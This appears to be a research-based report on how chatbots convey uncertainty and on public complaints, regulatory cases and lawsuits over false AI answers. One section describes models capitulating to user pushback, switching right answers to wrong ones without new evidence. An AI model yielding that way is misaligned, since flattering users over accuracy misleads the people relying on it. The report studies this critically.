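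The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging probably worked by making people more careful. With a first-person hedge, participants said they had used their own web search for 34% of answers, compared with 23% without one. Suspicion helped because the AI was wrong half the time, but it also made participants less accurate when the AI was right. Participants in the impersonal group got 95% of questions correct when the AI gave a right answer without a hedge, but only 83% when it hedged a right answer.

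The group without AI did best, but that result also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If people stayed as accurate as the table shows, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, those given plain AI answers would do better than those without AI once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 58%.

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the tool. On a five-point scale, their intention to use it averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with plain answers and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. A company that tested hedges only by asking users what they liked would have dropped the first-person version, which helped users most.

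### The gap between a model's confidence and the user's

Hedges should work better if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, and models have some information about which those are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that information reaches users. Each of the 301 participants read 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which participants did not see.

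The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did after reading the models' ordinary explanations. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models assigned the right one a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. Participants were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

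Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median length of 115 words, compared with 34 for the short ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. They simulated an honest chatbot by keeping only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's probability. Among those ratings, people's confidence tracked the models' accuracy better, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

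However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. A participant could learn that an answer was doubtful without knowing which of the others was correct. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. People who receive a warning also need a way to look up the answer.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

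A product can get its estimate from the model's probabilities, from repeated answers, or by asking the model how sure it is.

For a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. For the trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues had the model judge whether its own answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. These estimates were useful, but the models were overconfident on the exam questions and somewhat underconfident on trivia. As described earlier, post-training had also made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable.

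Uncertainty is harder to judge in long answers, because a low probability may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact. A model that could equally well write "large" or "big" will give each word a middling probability, even if it has the size right.

With repeated sampling, the product runs the same question through the model several times and bases its confidence score on how often the answers agree. DeepSeek gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which would correctly produce a low score. But ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, and if the model gives the same wrong drug dose all ten times, the product will show 100% confidence in a dangerous error.

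Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage is the easiest method, because it needs no access to the model's probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found these stated percentages less accurate than the probabilities, although careful prompts can improve them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* warns that current estimates are often overconfident when the answer is wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models also systematically fail to express uncertainty in ordinary prose, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

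A confidence display can be well calibrated without being useful. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and shows "70%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to check. Another chatbot might show 99% beside every right answer and 95% beside every wrong one. That separates them perfectly, but most users would trust both. Someone who sees 95% beside a wrong dose may also skip the medicine's leaflet, even if they would have read it had there been no number.

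### Percentages, labels and highlighted words

Numeric confidence scores and highlighting of uncertain words seem to appear mostly in experiments so far, while the main chatbots rely on notices, hedges and links. Many users say they would like more indication of uncertainty. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% said so for everyday questions such as recipes.

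But people disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even perfectly calibrated percentages could therefore mislead someone who thinks 85% means the answer has already been checked.

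Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. Most participants saw the answer with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or icons with a sentence of hedging or reassurance.

The displays had little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. They trusted percentages less than plain labels, even though most interviewees had said they preferred numbers. Each person saw only one screenshot and had nothing at stake, which may partly explain the small effects.

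Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence display, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by about 0.5 if it was right. Trust also fell further on average after high-confidence displays than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious displays may therefore be safer. Such displays would protect the chatbot's reputation, but overly cautious ones would also lead users to reject right answers.

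A single uncertainty score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared this kind of display with more detailed ones in an experiment with 192 people, who had to accept or reject a model's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single bar for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the model's reasoning, with a score for each step. A third saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. A control group saw no uncertainty display.

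| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 83% | 52% |
| Bar for whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Figure for each step | 82% | 52% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% |

Shading words made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, so it raised their trust without helping them tell the two apart. They may have assumed the unshaded words had been verified. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, but none of the displays made people's final decisions significantly more accurate.

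People shown the step-by-step diagram searched the web for about 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, whereas the control group searched for 34% of all answers. On those figures, the diagram mostly spared people searches they didn't need. But it also cut the share of answers for which people opened a link, from 56% to 32%, and the researchers worry that people were relying on the model's description of its uncertainty instead of outside evidence.

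Companies that express a chatbot's uncertainty in words face similar choices. *U-Lens* (2026) lists several that researchers have studied, including how strong the wording is, whose point of view it expresses, how much text it covers, and when and how prominently it appears.

### Explanations and source links

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all provide links to sources in some answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links help by giving 308 Americans eight hard questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The last column shows the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted, in percentage points.

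| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap in the first row is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often looked more plausible than the true ones. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as a good display should. Explanations raised acceptance of both. Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so a real product with links is most like the last row, where people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

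Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who chose to click may simply have been more careful. They still ended up with Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages tended to be accurate.

Some participants also wrote that they found an answer more credible if it had sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had none. In an app where nearly every answer links to sources, a lack of sources would rarely serve as a warning. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* notes that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant.

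Contradictions in Theta's explanations helped people spot errors. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would mean about half live there. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The sample was small, since only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. A company could still use software to find such contradictions and either point them out to users or have the model fix them before users see the answer.

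In real conversations, chatbots have often mentioned sources without linking to them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from chats up to October 2025. When the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The chat collections did not always keep the links that users saw, so the 1.33% figure is probably too low. Mentioning "official guidance" without a link makes an answer sound better supported but gives the reader no source to open.

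### Buttons for checking an answer and correcting stored facts

Google's Gemini lets users check an answer by clicking "Double-check response" below it. According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, Google Search then looks for pages on each statement. Gemini highlights a statement in green if the search found similar content, and in orange if it found content that is probably different or nothing relevant. It leaves a statement unhighlighted if there is too little information to evaluate it or if it was not meant as a fact.

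Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, presents the colours as a visual way to express uncertainty, but they come from a search rather than the model's own confidence. That helps when the model is confidently wrong, but green means only that a similar statement exists online. A search on Illingworth's false summary might find other pages about poetry and memory and turn the invented finding green. A true statement about a little-known study could also turn orange if no page mentions it.

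Users have to click the button, so it also depends on their already having some doubt. A newer version of Google's help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, leaves out the double-check button and describes only a Sources button, which opens a panel of links. A video tutorial from May 2026, *Gemini's Double-Check Response*, still showed the feature in a menu below the answer.

Some wrong answers come from what a chatbot has stored about the user. If ChatGPT has saved that a user is vegetarian and she has since started eating meat, it will keep suggesting vegetarian recipes. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "memory sources", which show which saved memories and past chats ChatGPT used to personalise an answer and let the user delete or correct anything out of date. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, so an old chat may still bring back the mistake after she corrects a saved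 memory. The feature only covers information about the user, so she can't use it to correct the model's errors about subjects such as medicine or history.

### When a user says the answer is wrong

Suppose a chatbot says the maximum dose is eight tablets a day, and the user replies that it is four. The chatbot should normally recheck before conceding or keeping its answer. If the user sends a photograph of the leaflet for the right product, the chatbot should correct the dose and explain what was wrong. If the leaflet is for stronger tablets, the chatbot should explain the difference and keep its answer. When a user corrects her own sister's name, the chatbot can accept the correction without rechecking.

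A recheck can stop too early, as an example in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant shows. A user solves √(x + 7) = x − 1, gets x = 3, and asks whether the algebra looks right. Both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant first approve the work, then substitute 3 into the equation and find that it fails. GPT-5.3 Instant answers that there is no solution. GPT-5.5 Instant rechecks the steps, finds the user's mistake and gets the correct solution, (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37.

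A chatbot should also treat a question differently from a correction. Biswas and Lin classify "Are you sure?" as checking and "The notice says Monday" as challenging. Asking "Are you sure?" gives the chatbot no new information, so it is a reason to recheck the answer but not evidence of an error.

Models often give in when users push back. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen and Llama families with several kinds of pushback, including appeals to authority and to emotion. The models switched from a right first answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time. The same kinds of pushback led them from a wrong first answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

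At those rates, pushback improves accuracy only if more than about three-quarters of the disputed answers are wrong. In the earlier invented example, users reported 38 wrong answers and 36 right ones. If they had instead disputed those answers in the chat, the models would have corrected about five of the wrong answers and changed about 15 of the right answers to wrong ones. Users who explain what is wrong should get better results.

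A company can't fix the problem just by making its model stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, when a model abandons a right answer although the user has offered no new information, from rational updating, when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Suppressing sycophancy can also make a model worse at updating. A model that also ignored photographs would not help the Brazilian employee who had to send them. A team therefore needs to test both behaviours and report them separately.

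Larger models also vary in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests on eleven frontier models. Because a model may change its answer without any pressure, they compared each response with what the model did when they deleted the user's objection. A model's rank for holding up when a user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to its rank for holding up against a challenge that offered no alternative. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without showing any work. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish between these behaviours.

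### Short experiments and daily use

Warning fatigue, in which people stop noticing a message they see too often, is a serious risk for any notice that appears under every answer. A hedge that prompts someone to search the web at first may have no effect after hundreds of questions. These experiments were too short to measure this. Participants spent a median of about 20 minutes on the hedging study and 15 on the study of links, and an average of six and a half minutes on Warren and colleagues' survey of screenshots.

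The experiments also made checking unusually easy or attractive. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a search panel sat beside the answers, and the researchers suspect that its prominence encouraged people to use it. Participants' accounts of their own checking are unreliable too. In the hedging study, those who saw AI answers said they had relied on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they had assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

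Most of the tasks were factual questions with one right answer, and in many of them the AI was wrong about half the time. But a person planning a trip or writing a report faces dozens of claims at once, most of them true. People may also be more careful about their own symptoms than about a stranger's medical question, or less careful if they get the answer they hoped for.

In conversations outside the laboratory, Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. This overstates how often people question or dispute answers in general, because the study left out answers that got no reply. It also misses users who checked another website without saying so. Users questioned and disputed hedged answers more often than others, with a slight tilt towards questions. The hedges may have prompted the questions, or chatbots may hedge more on subjects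 that people would question anyway.

A company could test these explanations by showing hedges to a random half of its users for several months. It would also need to know which answers people believed. Chat logs rarely record that, so the company could ask a sample of users a few days later what they had done with an answer, and check whether the answer was right.

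## When complaints reach the press, regulators and courts

Some complaints about false answers reach a newspaper, a regulator or a court, and one of these can change a product faster than thousands of private reports, such as thumbs-down ratings, which nobody outside the company sees. A public complaint is usually specific, because a journalist publishes the exact false statement, often with a screenshot. Other people can check it, and with a search engine they can often get the same answer by typing the same words. A public complaint is also harder to ignore, because reporters may keep writing about the fault until the company deals with it.

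The evidence for this comes from a few well-known cases, not a comparison of response times, and people tend to remember the cases where the company gave in.

A company can respond by blocking or correcting the answer to a particular question, turning a feature off for a whole subject, such as news, or changing the model or the way the product finds and uses sources. The last approach should also help with questions nobody has complained about.

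### Apple's news summaries

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools, can combine several notifications from an app into one short alert. In December 2024, some iPhone users received an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, the original notification called him a "CEO shooting suspect" and reported an outburst outside court. The BBC complained to Apple that month. It had a stronger reason to complain than most users because its logo appeared next to the false headline.

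Before the BBC noticed the problem, the journalist Ken Schwencke had caught a summary that shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). Apple left the feature running, and on 3 January 2025 summaries of BBC alerts falsely reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before play began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

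Apple first responded on 6 January, promising an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users". On 16 January, about a month after the BBC's complaint, Apple turned the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Other apps kept their summaries, which now appeared in italics.

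Apple had called the suspension temporary, and it brought the summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and in the public version that autumn. Users now had to choose whether to turn them on for news. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a red warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning, and an option to report concerns. Each news summary also carried a permanent line, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. Apple had also improved the underlying model but gave few details.

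There is little evidence on whether the errors became rarer. Ryan Christoffel writes in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* that he used to see about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps, but could not recall any since the news summaries returned. He also found no reports of new controversies. But this is one person's recollection, and it includes only the errors he noticed.

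AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model itself on 900 ambiguous social scenarios. In 15% of them the summary invented an association, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. The model is small enough to run on a phone, but its size alone doesn't explain the result, since a Google model about a third as large invented associations in only 6% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so the 15% is not an error rate for news alerts. Finding out whether the summaries have improved since January 2025 would require running the same test on the older model.

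### Google's AI Overviews in 2024

Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, across the US in mid-May 2024. Users soon shared screenshots of overviews that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. A Google spokesperson called these "isolated examples" and said the feature generally worked well. At the end of the month, Google published a fuller explanation titled *AI Overviews*.

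Hardly anyone had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", and few websites discussed the question seriously. But a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, which Google's search found and the overview presented as advice. Other bad advice, such as the suggestion to use glue, came from discussion forums. Google argued that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate as other AI products do, because they draw on web pages, and that most errors come from misreading questions or web pages, or from a lack of good sources. Users still received false statements presented as fact, but the cause affects the fix, since giving the model more knowledge would not have removed the joke from the search results.

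Google wrote that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one", and announced more than a dozen technical changes to its system. The software would detect nonsensical questions better, use less satire, and rely less on forum posts where they could give misleading advice. Google also added limits on when overviews appear for health questions and said it aimed not to show them for hard news.

The company published no error rate from before or after the changes. It said overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page, but gave no figure for either. It reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries produced an overview that broke its content policies. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure would not include an overview with a wrong date.

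Some public complaints were also false. Google said many of the screenshots were fake, including some that implied it had given dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit from March and April of that year, found that overviews appeared less often for political topics. This fits a lasting restriction on news, although politics and hard news differ. The restriction was incomplete, since NPR was able to test Google's summaries on false stories about the war in Ukraine that July. The audit is probably also the source of the one-in-nine figure given earlier for unsupported claims, so such claims were still common two years after the changes.

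### The liver test searches of January 2026

Despite Google's limits on health overviews, a more serious complaint followed in January 2026. *The Guardian* found that a search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" produced an overview with many numbers, none adjusted for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts called it dangerous because someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with the wrong range and skip a follow-up appointment.

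On 11 January *The Guardian* reported that Google had removed the overviews for this search and for one about "liver function tests". The Irish Examiner reprinted the report as *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*. Google declined to comment on individual removals but said it makes "broad improvements" where overviews lack context. *The Guardian* then tried slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", and still got overviews. Google said it was reviewing them.

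Google also left up overviews on cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong". It replied that the overviews linked to reputable sources and included guidance on when to seek expert advice. It told The Independent that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information "was not inaccurate".

Google and its critics could both be right about the liver figures, because a range can match a reliable website and still be wrong for a particular reader's test. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, also criticized the overviews for omitting that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

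### How long a fix lasts

A patch for one question can work immediately. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that the two liver searches still produced no overview on the Tuesday after *The Guardian*'s report. But that evidence covers only two days and two wordings. If, to use invented numbers, 1,000 people a day looked up normal liver results and 300 of them typed one of the blocked searches, the other 700 would still see an overview. A patch may also stop working when the company replaces the model, so staff would need to test the old question, in several wordings, on every new version.

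A topic restriction covers every wording, provided the software recognises the topic, and outsiders can easily check it by looking for a summary. The company can lift it at any time. Apple's restriction on news summaries lasted from January 2025 until that autumn. It also removed correct summaries, a loss to anyone who found them useful.

Only a change to the system can fix errors that nobody has reported, but such a change is the hardest fix to verify. Outsiders would need results for the old and new versions on the same questions, and neither Apple nor Google published them in these cases. A company can also undo a harmful update by restoring an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it then loses whatever the update had improved.

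### False claims about private people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. The answer got his home town and number of sons right, and the age gap between the two boys was about the same as between his real sons. These details could have made the rest more believable to somebody who knew him.

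Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025, noyb then filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority. This was noyb's second complaint against OpenAI, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. OpenAI told the BBC that ChatGPT's answer about Holmen came from an older version and that it had since updated its models (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

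The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Norway also applies. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. According to noyb, the false story breaks this rule, and OpenAI's warning that its output may be inaccurate amounts to admitting that it can't comply. OpenAI could reply that the law requires only reasonable steps, and that its warnings, newer models and web search meet that standard. The Norwegian authority does not appear to have published a decision.

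The complaint accepts that web search may have made the false story less likely, but search doesn't change what the model learned in training. The model may invent another story if it answers without searching or if a developer uses it without a search tool. If it searches for Holmen, it will now find news reports that repeat the false accusation in order to deny it, and it could misread them.

A company can instead add a filter that stops any answer containing a particular name, though this doesn't change the model either. A misspelling might get past the filter, and it would also block true statements about the person and answers about others with the same name. Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) mentions that OpenAI removed a false claim of corruption about the Australian politician Brian Hood after he threatened legal action. Such a removal protects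 the person who complained but not others the model describes falsely.

noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model, meaning to train it further, until its answers about Holmen are accurate. Deletion is simple for the saved conversation but not for the model, which may never have stored the story and may have made it up on the spot. Fine-tuning could work for Holmen, though OpenAI might have to repeat it for each new model. The training text probably contained almost nothing about him, so the most accurate answer would have been that ChatGPT didn't know who he was. A model that abstained more reliably on unfamiliar names would protect other private people too, including those who never think to look themselves up.

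noyb also asked for a temporary limit on the use of Holmen's data, and for a fine. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* notes. But regulators can be slow. When noyb filed, Poland's authority had been investigating another complaint about ChatGPT since September 2023 without reaching a decision, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025). Apple had withdrawn its news summaries about a month after the BBC complained.

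### Air Canada's refund advice

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto at full price and applied within 90 days, but did not get the discount.

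In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), does not record whether the airline updated the chatbot.

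To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed customers a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that the correct rule was one click away. The tribunal answered that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

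On 14 February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The decision contains two C$10 mistakes in its sums, without which the damages would have been C$670.88.)

The case shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's false statements about the company's rules, at least when a customer relies on them and loses money. It is a weaker precedent for general assistants, because a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada was describing its own policy to its own customer. The error may not have been a hallucination in the technical sense. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

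### Walters v. OpenAI

The radio host Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI even though ChatGPT's statement about him was plainly false. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several unsuccessful attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *AI one year on*). Walters, who had no part in the lawsuit, sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind.

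Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 for three reasons, which Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes as independent. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), and Riehl admitted that he had not believed the accusation. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not recover damages.

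Disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI, but the ruling doesn't establish that they are always enough. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), the legal scholar Eric Goldman argues that the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He adds that if disclaimers alone defeated such claims, this whole type of lawsuit would be pointless. Walters would have had a much stronger case if a reader had believed the accusation and acted on it, for instance by cancelling his programme.

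noyb rejects the idea that a company can publish false claims about people and excuse them with a small disclaimer. There is a practical objection too. If courts reward warnings, companies have a legal reason to keep the standing notices that, as described earlier, can't help users tell a right answer from a wrong one. On the other side, a company that could never rely on a warning might have to stop its chatbot from discussing living people at all.

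Goldman also notes that the court gave weight to standard industry practice when it considered OpenAI's conduct. A company could then defend itself by testing its models as carefully as its rivals do. That gives a company with poor tests a reason to improve them, but it does little to protect the public if the industry's standard is low.

### Rulings against Google in 2026

In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike an ordinary search result, which links to someone else's page, an overview is new text that Google's model writes, and it may contain an accusation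 that appears on none of the pages it cites. Google is contesting the ruling, so it may be overturned.

If it does, Google may name fewer businesses. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search tools will become cautious and leave out businesses whose identity is ambiguous. Nobody has yet measured such an effect. Being left out would be an improvement for a publisher that an overview might otherwise link to a scam, but a small shop with a common name could lose customers even though no overview had ever said anything false about it.

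On 24 July 2026, Google failed to end a US defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision allows the case to continue but does not establish that Google defamed him. OpenAI also failed to get Walters's case dismissed early, but won after both sides had gathered evidence.

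### Whether publicity directs effort to the wrong errors

Critics argue that companies focus on whatever embarrasses them most. The jokes about glue and rocks became famous in May 2024, but Indicator, a publication about online deception, was more worried that AI Overviews had misidentified poisonous mushrooms and given the wrong treatment for a rattlesnake bite. An Associated Press report in Newsday likewise called many of the errors silly and others dangerous. Google said that practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so fixing the answer to that question would have protected almost no one.

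But a silly error can expose a serious fault. The software that repeated dietary advice from a satirical article could have repeated medical advice from one, and Google's limits on satire and forum posts apply to both kinds of advice. Apple's response to one false headline about a murder suspect protected readers of every news app. Journalists also investigate errors that aren't funny. *The Guardian* investigated answers to routine questions about blood tests because experts considered the answers dangerous.

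Publicity helps much less with errors that only the user sees. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, points out that when people ask a chatbot about magnesium or probiotics, no one else reads the answer, so no one challenges it. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The claim about reporting is too strong if it includes reports to the company, since Gemini and ChatGPT both have feedback buttons, but health authorities and independent researchers can't count those reports because they stay with the company. *The Guardian*'s reporters could retype a search about liver tests to see what Google displayed, but they couldn't recreate a stranger's private conversation because they didn't have everything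 that person had already told the chatbot about their symptoms.
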